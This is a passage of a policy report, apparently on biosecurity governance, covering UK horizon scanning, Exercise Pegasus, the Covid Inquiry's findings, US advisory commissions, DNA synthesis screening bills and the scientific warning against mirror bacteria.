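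No published document describes a formal route for sharing information between this subgroup and the panel of outside experts. A company might find that a new protein-design tool can produce a toxin that current screening would miss, while defence scientists learn that a hostile group has been asking about that toxin. Either fact alone might not seem urgent, but together they would be. The company would naturally report to the panel, and the defence scientists to the subgroup. Someone would then have to notice the connection, most likely a minister or official who happened to see both sets of papers.

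The government withholds some of its biosecurity work for national-security reasons, so better links may exist out of public view. But its aims for the year to July 2027 include developing a "coordinated and strategic approach to industry and external engagement for biological security", which suggests that officials find the present contacts uncoordinated.

Defence works with companies and universities on particular tasks. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research agency, leads a consortium on microbial forensics, the study of where a pathogen came from and whether someone engineered it. More than 150 people from government, academia and industry in six countries attended the consortium's second annual event, where they studied the 2001 anthrax letters and the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's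 work, and UK Defence Innovation have also launched a £2 million competition for ideas such as sensors that detect biological agents in crowded places.

In projects like these, officials choose the problem and outsiders help to solve it. This approach works well for getting a better sensor, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that nobody in government has thought of, because a company bidding for an air-sampling contract has little reason to mention its concerns about other risks.

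### The Biothreats Radar

The Biothreats Radar is a Cabinet Office tool that tracks biological incidents as they happen. It combines data from across government with open-source intelligence (publicly available information, such as news reports). It covers diseases of people, animals and plants, and helps officials decide which need attention first. By July 2026, 14 departments and agencies were using it, according to the UK government.

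Much of the work behind the tool is getting departments to share data they already have. Government analysts can now search a catalogue of 49 important pathogen datasets and request access through a single service. Officials plan to add more than 70 datasets, and to connect the Radar to new data from hospitals, sewage and air sampling. They also intend to extend the sharing of classified data, which would bring in some of what defence and intelligence agencies know.

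Some of the hospital data will come from metagenomics, a method that reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one named pathogen. It could pick up an engineered virus that no doctor had thought to look for. Among patients with severe respiratory illness, it has produced a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. If cases double every three days, a two-day delay means about 59 per cent more cases (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59).

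Officials used the Radar in a real emergency in 2026, after an outbreak of Andes hantavirus linked to the cruise ship MV Hondius in April. The UK Health Security Agency led the British response, which included a mobile laboratory on Saint Helena, contact tracing and a military parachute drop of medical help to Tristan da Cunha. The government has not explained what the Radar contributed, so it is unclear whether it prompted an important decision or only displayed information already known from the ship.

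Even an improved Radar would still be a tool for monitoring outbreaks, so it might not detect the misuse of a new technology until there were victims. To anticipate such technology, officials need preprints, company plans and AI test results, which they get mainly through other channels, such as the outside experts' panel and the AI Security Institute.

Reports of suspicious DNA orders could help connect the two kinds of monitoring. A sudden rise in attempts to buy DNA from one dangerous virus would be a useful signal before anyone fell ill, and would fit easily with the Radar's other data. But in Britain the figures would be incomplete because the screening guidance is voluntary.

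### Exercise Pegasus

Officials tested the Radar during Exercise Pegasus, which the government describes as the largest pandemic exercise in UK history. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists its three main dates as 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. The first day covered the emergence of a disease, the second covered attempts to contain it, and the third covered efforts to limit the damage. Thousands of people took part, from emergency crews to ministers, and the organisers also involved businesses and academics.

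The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Choosing one was sensible because British planners before 2020 had prepared almost entirely for influenza. The design team, which included epidemiologists and behavioural scientists, kept the details secret so that participants would react as they would in a real crisis.

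Pegasus began after a disease had emerged, so it tested the response to an outbreak. Nothing published suggests that it also tested anyone's ability to spot a dangerous technology beforehand. The government says it "formally validated" the Radar during the exercise, but has not published the results. Useful results would include how long the Radar took to flag the virus and how many false alarms it raised over the same period.

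The report on Pegasus does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. Live participation in Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so the report would have been due by early February 2026. But the government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026, and a minister told the House of Lords in January that the report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the three months start after the recovery phase, the report could be roughly on time.

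The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, already draws on early findings from the exercise. Companies and academics outside government cannot yet check whether the government drew the right lessons.

### What earlier inquiries found

In 2014, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the government's horizon scanning, which the Cabinet Office had reorganised a year earlier. The committee wanted more involvement from people outside government and a larger role for the Government Office for Science. That office now publishes the government's guidance on futures work, which at least partly meets the second request. The biosecurity panel's records suggest less progress on openness to outsiders.

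The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) gives a much harsher verdict, this one on how the country prepared for a pandemic. A pandemic had been at the top of government risk registers for a decade before COVID-19, but officials prepared for it poorly. The main plan dated from 2011 and assumed influenza, and nobody had updated it after the outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola. It dealt mainly with how to cope with large numbers of sick and dead people, and included little about preventing the spread. For other dangerous infections, the public health agency had planned for a few hundred cases.

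The register correctly warned of a pandemic, but the warning was too general to be useful in the response, and planners took it to mean flu.

The Inquiry found that officials and advisers had wrongly agreed that the UK was well prepared, that plans for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and that they did not need to study measures such as social distancing in advance. Outside praise had encouraged the first belief. In 2019, an index produced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins ranked the UK second in the world for health security.

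Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two disagreed, including Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency. The Inquiry accepted that groupthink had played a part, but noted that the word only describes an outcome and that its cause still has to be explained.

One cause was narrow remits. Members of an expert group on behavioural science, for instance, had little say in what they examined. The American biosecurity board has the same weakness, since it can consider only the questions officials send it. Another cause was that scientific groups often gave ministers a single agreed view, and ministers rarely asked what the experts had disagreed about. There was also no permanent body to check, across the separate groups, whether the government was getting the right advice from the right people. Chris Whitty,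 the chief medical officer for England, told the Inquiry that everyone wants scientific advice in an emergency, but between emergencies "you have to kind of elbow your way in".

Whitty defended giving ministers a single agreed view in the middle of a crisis, arguing that having to choose between competing scientific opinions would not help them. The Inquiry thought this might be true during an emergency, but not before one, when ministers have time to ask questions. The Inquiry seems right, and its point applies even more strongly to emerging technology, where the dissenter may be the only person who has seen the new product.

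Politicians can also notice things that experts miss. In Exercise Cygnus, a flu exercise in 2016, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. Hunt refused, and thought a health secretary was not usually the best person to make such a decision. Officials then wrote new procedures for it. The Inquiry fairly credits this change to Hunt's lack of expertise, but it happened only because the exercise required a minister to decide.

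The Inquiry's main remedy for groupthink was regular use of red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in the government's evidence, plans and advice. A good team includes some people who know the subject and others who are simply good at finding weak arguments. The Ministry of Defence had published guidance on red teams in 2010, ten years before the pandemic, yet the Inquiry found little evidence that the government used them regularly outside risk assessment.

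The Inquiry also recommended an independent body, established by law, to assess the country's preparedness and advise on it. It called for a temporary version within a year, by July 2025.

The Inquiry welcomed the 2023 biosecurity strategy's appointment of a lead minister and a group of chief scientific advisers to challenge policy. But it objected that the strategy set no deadlines, so the public could not tell whether the government had failed.

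### What the government had done by late 2026

Keir Starmer's Labour government responded to the Inquiry's first report and says it has made significant changes to how it handles crises. It revised the central crisis manual in April 2025, ran the Pegasus exercise that autumn, and in March 2026 replaced the 2011 flu plan with a pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion.

In its reply to the Inquiry's second report, on decision-making, the UK government (2026) promised to improve how it chooses experts for SAGE, the scientific group that advises ministers in emergencies. It would refresh its register of experts, and might eventually invite anyone to apply. The Inquiry also wanted routine publication of advice and minutes during an emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security, but the government said it would publish SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate", which leaves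 the choice with officials.

The government has made less visible progress on the two recommendations that would bring in the most outside challenge. It does not appear to have created the independent body, even in temporary form. The July 2026 progress report mentions only one red-teaming project, which concerns the security of pathogens and toxins. The quarterly subgroup of chief scientific advisers is supposed to challenge policy, but its members work for the departments whose policies they question, and the Inquiry wanted people from outside to do this.

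The UK government reports progress on all 15 of the biosecurity strategy's intended outcomes, and considers itself on track to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. This is the government's assessment of its own work, and some parts are easier to check than others:

| Commitment | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend hospital metagenomics from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30 | 18 sites active |
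| Build a network of national biosecurity centres | More than £1.83 billion announced, including £1 billion for animal and plant health at Weybridge and £580 million for defence research at Porton Down |
| Put the guidance on DNA screening into practice | Officials had surveyed how many people follow it, and would decide within a year whether to make it law |
| Reduce the risks of AI-enabled biology | Officials would look at options for a law "as soon as parliamentary time allows" |

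The spending is impressive, but most of it goes on laboratories, which are more useful for studying and fighting disease than for foreseeing new technologies. The last two commitments matter most for dual-use risk but are the least definite. On DNA screening, the UK has fallen behind the United States, which now has a binding policy for federally funded research.

The progress report came out on 14 July 2026, and a new prime minister took over within days. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records that on 20 July Louise Haigh became Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the post previously held by Darren Jones, who had signed the report. The new prime minister also merged the science department, which had set up the biosecurity council, into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, said in its *Changes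 to government science department* that science must be "in no way a junior partner" in the new department.

The new government has continued work on the Inquiry's recommendations, and in October it published the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard, redesigned in November, that tracks what the government has carried out. Ministers also have new criticisms to answer in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, which covers risk assessment, data sharing, emergency exercises and the role of private companies.

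The future of the outside experts' panel is less clear. Chris McDonald became science minister in July. The UK government's *Chris McDonald MP* (2025), a profile it keeps up to date, lists engineering biology among the minister's responsibilities, so McDonald has presumably inherited the panel from Vallance. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced who chairs the panel or when it will next meet.

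## Do commissions that include politicians get their warnings acted on?

The United States has tried several ways of letting the people who can act on a warning help write it, with mixed results. Commissions close to Congress have got many modest measures into law, mostly through the annual defence policy act. But Congress has not passed mandatory screening of DNA orders, the proposal that most directly addresses the misuse of biology.

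Four bodies allow a rough comparison because each gave politicians a different role.

| Body | Years | Politicians' role | Form of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | 1972–1995 | Twelve sitting legislators governed it | Options |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 2014 onwards | Former politicians are members | Recommendations |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) | 2018–2021 | Legislators chose most members, but none served | Recommendations and draft laws |
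| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) | 2022–2026 | Legislators chose every member, and four served | Recommendations |

### Who sat on the biotechnology commission

Congress created NSCEB through the defence act for 2022 to study how new biotechnology would affect national defence. Party leaders in both chambers and the leaders of the two armed services committees chose the members, according to NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. Four of the 11 members are sitting legislators, two from each party: Senators Todd Young, the chair, and Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna.

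Most of the others come from defence and intelligence. Dov Zakheim was the Pentagon's chief financial officer, Dawn Meyerriecks ran science and technology at the CIA, and Paul Arcangeli led the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, worked on technology at the National Security Council, and Alexander Titus has worked on biotechnology for both the Pentagon and private companies. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Angela Belcher is an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All four sectors were therefore represented, but none of the 11 members is known mainly for work on infectious disease or laboratory safety.

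The commission had access to far more information than most expert panels. It held more than 1,800 consultations, studied classified and public material, visited sites across the country and met foreign officials and technology leaders, according to Mondaq's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's Final Report Includes Recommendations to Boost*. Its final report, published on 8 April 2025, made 49 recommendations.

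### How many recommendations became law

By the commission's own count, 26 provisions in law reflected 25 of its recommendations "either in full or in part" by 1 August 2026 (NSCEB, 2026). If all 25 are among the 49 in its final report, 51 per cent of that report's recommendations were at least partly in law within 16 months of its publication.

The total doesn't separate full adoption from partial. If all 25 were partial and each earned half a point, the score would fall to about 26 per cent (12.5 ÷ 49). If only full adoption counted, it could be anywhere from zero to 51 per cent. The unit of counting has also changed. NSCEB's *Year in Review & Year Ahead* (2026) reported legislative action on 32 "provisions" by January, while in June NSCEB (2026) reported action on 35 "recommendations". One recommendation can produce several provisions, so the two figures don't show how much progress Congress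 made between January and June.

Even a provision that becomes law may require very little. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defence act. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists seven key biotechnology items in that version, and five are requests for a briefing, a report or a review. A briefing on shelf-stable blood may be useful, but it is much easier to get than a new office or a binding rule.

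Following individual proposals gives a better idea of what the commission achieved.

| Proposal | Furthest point reached | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop federal contractors from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers | Law since December 2025 | Adopted in a revised form |
| Set up a White House office to coordinate biotechnology | Bills in both chambers | Not adopted |
| Create a public fund to invest in important technology companies | House bill, with no Senate sponsor by June 2026 | Not adopted |
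| Require screening of synthetic DNA orders | Bills in both chambers, and a White House policy for federally funded buyers | Partly adopted, but not by Congress |

A White House biotechnology office was one of the main requests of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). A bill to create the office followed soon after the commission's report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. More than a year later, a House committee asked only for a report on the resources such an initiative would need, and NSCEB listed this request among the provisions reflecting its recommendations. In September 2026, Senator Young was still asking for a biotechnology leader who "has the president's ear" (Maddox 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*).

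The total may rise a little, because Congress had not finished the 2027 defence act by mid-October. The full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The White House had also acted on nine of the commission's recommendations by January 2026. Some of these may be among the 25 that are in law, so adding the two numbers could count some recommendations twice.

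### An AI commission without legislators

The older commission on AI is a useful test because no sitting legislator belonged to it. Leaders of congressional committees appointed 12 of its 15 members, and the defence and commerce secretaries appointed the other three. Schmidt chaired it, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, former officials, and academics.

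Congress still passed a number of NSCAI's ideas into law, some of them before the commission had finished its work. NSCAI sent Congress interim recommendations and later published draft legislation with its final report, which saved congressional staff much of the work. The defence act for 2021 put the Pentagon's AI centre under the deputy defence secretary, close to what the commission had asked for. It also set up a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, another of the commission's proposals, and a pilot of the resource opened in 2024.

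The larger proposals did worse. The commission recommended a technology council led by the vice president and a new academy to train digital specialists for the government, but Congress created neither. It also recommended raising annual spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion by 2026, and spending fell far short. NSCEB's record is much the same, so having legislators as members may matter less than having legislators choose the members and having a defence act to amend every year.

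NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, warned that AI could help someone engineer a more lethal pathogen, a year before researchers published the drug-discovery experiment that turned up toxic molecules. The report recommended updating the national biodefence strategy, and the White House published a new one in October 2022. By then COVID-19 had given the government a much stronger reason to update it, so the report's influence is hard to separate from the pandemic's.

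Critics said the AI commission was too close to industry, because its members were advising the government to spend more in a field where several of their companies sold services. The commission also resisted disclosure until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. Judges ruled that it had to release records and open its meetings to the public. NSCEB belongs to the legislative branch, where the disclosure laws behind those rulings do not apply, so outsiders are less able to find out how it reached its conclusions.

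### A private commission of former politicians

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has connections in Congress but no official standing. Former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge led it at the start. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the commission describes itself as a privately funded body of former high-level policymakers.

Its first report, in 2015, asked for a single national biodefence strategy. Congress required one in a defence act the following year, and the White House published it in 2018. The commission also wanted the vice president to lead biodefence, but no administration accepted this. A year after the first report, the commission found that the government had completed very few of the steps the commission wanted done by then. This progress count was more candid than NSCEB's because it separated finished work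 from partial progress.

The commission's latest update, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026), does not include a similar tally. It adds AI to a list of 15 technologies the commission considers priorities for biodefence. It calls for secure testing of AI models before release, better disease surveillance, and screening that can adapt to AI-designed sequences. It also makes a good case for sharing information between sectors, because AI developers need to know which threats the government is worried about and agencies need access to the most advanced commercial models.

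The update's warning came late. Researchers had demonstrated the misuse of a drug-discovery tool more than four years earlier, and AI companies were already testing their models for biological risks. The update also names no official who should act, no sum of money and no deadline, so an agency head could agree with all of it and do nothing. The commission's 2015 request for a strategy was far more specific, which may partly explain why it succeeded.

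### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave politicians more control than any of these commissions did, but its advice was less direct. Congress created it in 1972 because members felt they depended on the executive branch and lobbyists for technical information. Six senators and six representatives governed it, with equal numbers from each party. They approved the subjects of its studies, and staff carried out each study with help from an advisory panel that usually included people from companies, universities and interest groups.

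An OTA report set out what was known, what was uncertain and what Congress might do. It described the likely effects of each option but did not recommend one. The lack of a recommendation made it easier for both parties to trust the analysis and let a study proceed even when board members disagreed about policy. It also makes it almost impossible to judge whether Congress acted on a report, because whatever Congress did, including nothing, was often one of the options.

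The office took biological weapons seriously before most politicians did. In 1993, it estimated that an aircraft spreading anthrax over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. In 1996, Congress approved a major programme to prepare cities for such attacks, but a Japanese cult's release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway the year before probably did more than the estimate to persuade legislators.

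By then OTA had closed. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and wanted to show that Congress would cut its own costs first. OTA was an easy target, with a budget of about $22 million and few voters who had heard of it. Critics said its studies took too long, often more than a year, and duplicated work available elsewhere. Some Republicans also thought it leaned towards the Democrats, partly because it had questioned whether President Reagan's missile defence plan would work. Congress closed it even though six Republican legislators sat on its board and several Republicans defended it.

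Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it. Two other congressional agencies now do parts of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains policy choices, usually faster and in less technical depth than OTA did. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Its assessments also tend to offer policy options. Neither agency has a board of legislators choosing which technologies to study, so a subject may wait until a committee or a member asks about it.

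### How synthesis screening became a bill

Mandatory nucleic acid screening shows how long an expert warning can take to reach Congress. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, using its published genetic sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Gerald Epstein had directed OTA's study of biological and other weapons in the 1990s.

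NSABB called for screening standards in 2006, but the government relied on voluntary guidance until 2024, when it set a rule for federally funded buyers. One of the main steps towards a law for all suppliers was the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2023. The advocacy group ARI (2026) credits it as the first proposal for mandatory standards.

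- **April 2025:** NSCEB recommended reforming biosafety and biosecurity oversight.
- **January 2026:** Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, known as S.3741.

As AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains, S.3741 would make the Commerce Department write binding rules requiring every supplier selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders. The screening would be checked through audits and test attempts to get dangerous orders past it. The bill would also start a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers.

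*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) says that NSCEB's recommendation partly inspired the bill. But Congress already had a proposal for a legal requirement two years before the commission reported, and experts had been asking for standards for much longer. The commission seems to have given an existing proposal more political weight.

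In June 2026, 69 leaders in AI and national security, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. A House bill with similar aims, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

Neither bill had passed by 12 November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unless the bills pass before then, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NSCEB will not be able to help in the new Congress, because its legal authority expires on 31 December.

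A weaker bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), has got further. The House passed it on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. It supports the development of technical standards but does not make suppliers follow them. The House Science Committee presents this as an advantage in *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, promising to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

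The delay also matters because AI tools can now design proteins that work like known toxins but have unfamiliar sequences. Teran notes that analysts worry S.3741 relies too much on matching orders against known sequences. A law that would have closed most of the gap in 2010 might close less of it in 2027, unless its rules also require suppliers to check what a sequence could do.

### Did the members recommend what they already wanted?

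A commission that includes legislators may have a high success rate simply because its members recommend bills they already meant to pass. In that case, the rate would show how good they are at passing laws but little about the value of the commission's warnings.

The ban on certain Chinese suppliers, known as the BIOSECURE Act, fits this explanation quite well. Congress was considering it long before NSCEB's final report. The bill failed in the 2023–24 session, and negotiators cut it from the 2025 defence act at the last minute, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025). Senator Bill Hagerty revived it in July 2025, and President Trump signed a revised version that December, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026). The commission's support may have helped, but the bill already had plenty of support.

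The timing of smaller measures raises a similar doubt. Congress enacted a set of NSCEB's proposals in December 2024, only seven months after the commission made them and before its final report (NSCEB, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions*, 2024). Commissioners also sponsor bills based on their own recommendations. For instance, Khanna and Bice sponsor the investment fund bill, and Khanna sponsors two on the biotechnology workforce.

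The commission has also influenced legislators who are not commissioners, including Cotton, Klobuchar and Hagerty. Rogue Scholar (2025) describes other members of a congressional biotechnology group turning parts of the report into legislation. Membership evidently gives legislators a reason to introduce a bill, but it does not secure the votes to pass it. The investment fund, which two commissioners sponsor, has made little progress.

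Settling the matter would require checking, for each of the 25 recommendations now in law, whether a similar bill existed before the commission began work on the subject. NSCEB's totals do not separate these cases. Until someone checks, the fairest reading is that the commission sped up some measures and received credit for others. Speed is still valuable when a risk is growing, so an unoriginal recommendation may be worth making.

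### Competition with China

NSCEB meant its main recommendations to help the United States "outrun and slow down" China in biotechnology. Its 2026 review opens with a warning that America is losing a global race. giant.fm's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Urges Swift Action to Protect U.S* lists the six main themes of the commission's report, which include national leadership, private investment, defence, the workforce and work with allies. None of the six is devoted to preventing accidents or misuse. The recommendation behind S.3741, number 4.4a, appears under the heading "Out-innovate our strategic competitors".

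The bills that followed are similarly balanced. Of five that NSCEB highlighted from May 2026, two concern the workforce, one would build facilities to scale up production, and one would improve measurement in biology. Only the fifth, on biodefence diplomacy, deals directly with biosecurity. Industry has encouraged the emphasis on growth. According to Bio.News' *BIO CEO hails congressional report on threat of China dominating biotech*, Young and Bice attended a reception for the report's first anniversary that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's main lobby group, helped organise.

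This does not prove that competition crowded out attention to risk, because Congress might otherwise have ignored biotechnology. Rivalry with China unites legislators who agree on little else, and it gives biosecurity measures a place in defence bills that are almost certain to pass. The Senate committee's 2027 defence bill, for example, would require the Pentagon to assess the biosecurity risks of AI models and stop buying those that fail its standards. Cotton cited both risk and competition in arguing for S.3741, warning that American innovations could fall into the wrong hands or that outdated policies could hold them back (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026).

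The two aims conflict when safety costs money or requires cooperation. A company that must check every customer may fill orders more slowly than a foreign competitor that does not, so a legislator worried about competition has a reason to prefer voluntary standards. Cooperation with China is harder still, although each country would benefit from early warning by the other, because an engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory in one could reach the other within days. Teran reports that American and Chinese experts still discuss biosecurity and AI safety unofficially, and that the US treasury secretary hinted at official cooperation after a summit in May 2026. But a commission that recommends measures partly to slow China down is poorly placed to propose sharing warnings with it.

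## How have scientists and companies handled new risks outside government?

Scientists and companies have sometimes spotted a new biological risk, warned each other and changed their plans without waiting for a law. Two recent cases went fairly well. In December 2024, researchers who had once hoped to build "mirror" bacteria joined a public warning against doing so. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft publicly disclosed a weakness in DNA screening after helping suppliers fix most of it. Both efforts depended on voluntary cooperation and gave no one the power to stop people who refused.

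### How mirror life went from a research goal to a warning

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life mostly uses only one form of each, with "right-handed" DNA and proteins made of "left-handed" parts. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and ordinary life cannot evolve into one, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

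In 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Synthetic biologists did not seriously consider this threat at the time because a whole mirror organism seemed so remote, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026).

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, an American government funder. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation then funded a group of researchers to work towards mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million. Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union also supported mirror biology.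 John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the Virginia meeting, told Ornes that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Without that expertise, no one at the meeting could describe the danger, so the ethicists had little basis for objecting.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the first to pursue the problem of mirror cells. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016 and began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research in 2019. In February 2022, Esvelt described the worry to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. Zimmer (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy then brought researchers working on mirror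 cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists.

From late 2023, the group asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, took part and became convinced of the danger. So did Glass, after a visit from Relman and an Open Philanthropy scientist in early 2024. Chemists in the group learned how far biologists had got in assembling cells from scratch, and the biologists learned that chemists could now make large mirror molecules. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first thought antibodies would protect against mirror cells, since the body can make antibodies against any shape, but then realised that the body might never start making them, because the cells that detect invaders rely on receptors shaped for ordinary molecules.

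The group discussed this privately for almost three years. In the second half of 2024, its members briefed the White House, American defence officials, the British and Singaporean governments and the United Nations, but reached the Chinese government only indirectly. They then published a 299-page technical report alongside an article in *Science*.

The *Technical report on mirror bacteria* explains why its authors made their concerns public, although they don't think publicity is always the best way to deal with a threat. They reasoned that the people most likely to build mirror bacteria were well-meaning scientists, who could not avoid a danger they had never heard of. Someone who wanted to cause harm would learn little of immediate use, because success within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. This reasoning is convincing for a technology that is expensive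 and still far off, but it would be much weaker for a cheap method that already worked.

In the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They said funders should refuse to support attempts to create them, and governments should prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or enough mirror proteins to build a cell. Built-in safeguards did not reassure them, because a bacterium engineered to need a nutrient found only in laboratories might evolve to live without it or escape through human error, and another laboratory could remove the safeguard. They wanted no new restrictions on individual mirror proteins or short pieces of mirror DNA, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

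The 38 authors came from nine countries and included specialists in all the relevant parts of biology. Most were academics, so the group varied far more by discipline than by sector.

### How strong is the warning?

A mirror bacterium could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but blood contains some it could use, such as glycerol, because they have no mirror form. Adamala and colleagues note that many common bacteria can grow on such nutrients alone.

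Next, the bacterium would have to survive inside a host. Experiments show that the immune system has difficulty cutting up mirror proteins to inspect them, and that these proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. James Smith, a co-author, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that inherited immune disorders offer a rough comparison. In one, the immune system cannot respond properly to the usual signs of bacteria, and about 30 per cent of patients die before age two. Finally, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of its other predators might not be able to digest it, so it could spread through soil and water.

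Each step has some support, but no one has tested them together in a living mirror organism. That experiment would settle the matter, but the authors want to prevent it.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the second step. He says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics should also work on mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. Perrin expects drug-resistant versions of ordinary pathogens to be a much greater threat. Other critics point out that some cell-surface sugars already exist in both forms and the immune system can recognise either.

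The reply on antibiotics is fairly strong. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that a few would work, but that treating all the affected crops, wildlife and ecosystems would probably be impossible. The evidence on immunity is more mixed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for experiments on both questions, none of which requires a mirror organism. These experiments seem a better use of money than another conference, because the results could change minds on either side.

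Some scientists object instead to the timing of the warning. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, placed them at "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity. According to Smith, most synthetic biologists in the field estimate that creating a mirror organism will take 10 to 30 years. Smith also cites estimates that $500 million to $1 billion would be enough to do it sooner. George Church, who co-wrote the warning, thinks it could happen within a couple of years.

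Even if the critics are right about the timing, scientists would lose little by not taking the last step. Mirror bacteria might be useful for making mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways. A small chance of global catastrophe outweighs such a modest benefit.

The earlier steps are harder to judge, especially making a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and nobody has yet made a mirror version. Adamala would stop there, because little work might then remain to make a living mirror cell. Zhu wants to go ahead, because a mirror ribosome could produce drugs more efficiently and is still far from a living cell. A mirror ribosome could not reproduce by itself, so they disagree mainly about how much work would remain after it. Smith admits that nobody knows, though research on ordinary synthetic cells may give a better idea.

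Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues that the red line should not be "just before the final bad outcome". At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks. A line can meet both aims if it is narrow and comes early. For example, a ban on assembling a full mirror genome would still allow nearly all drug research.

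### Who responded, and how independently

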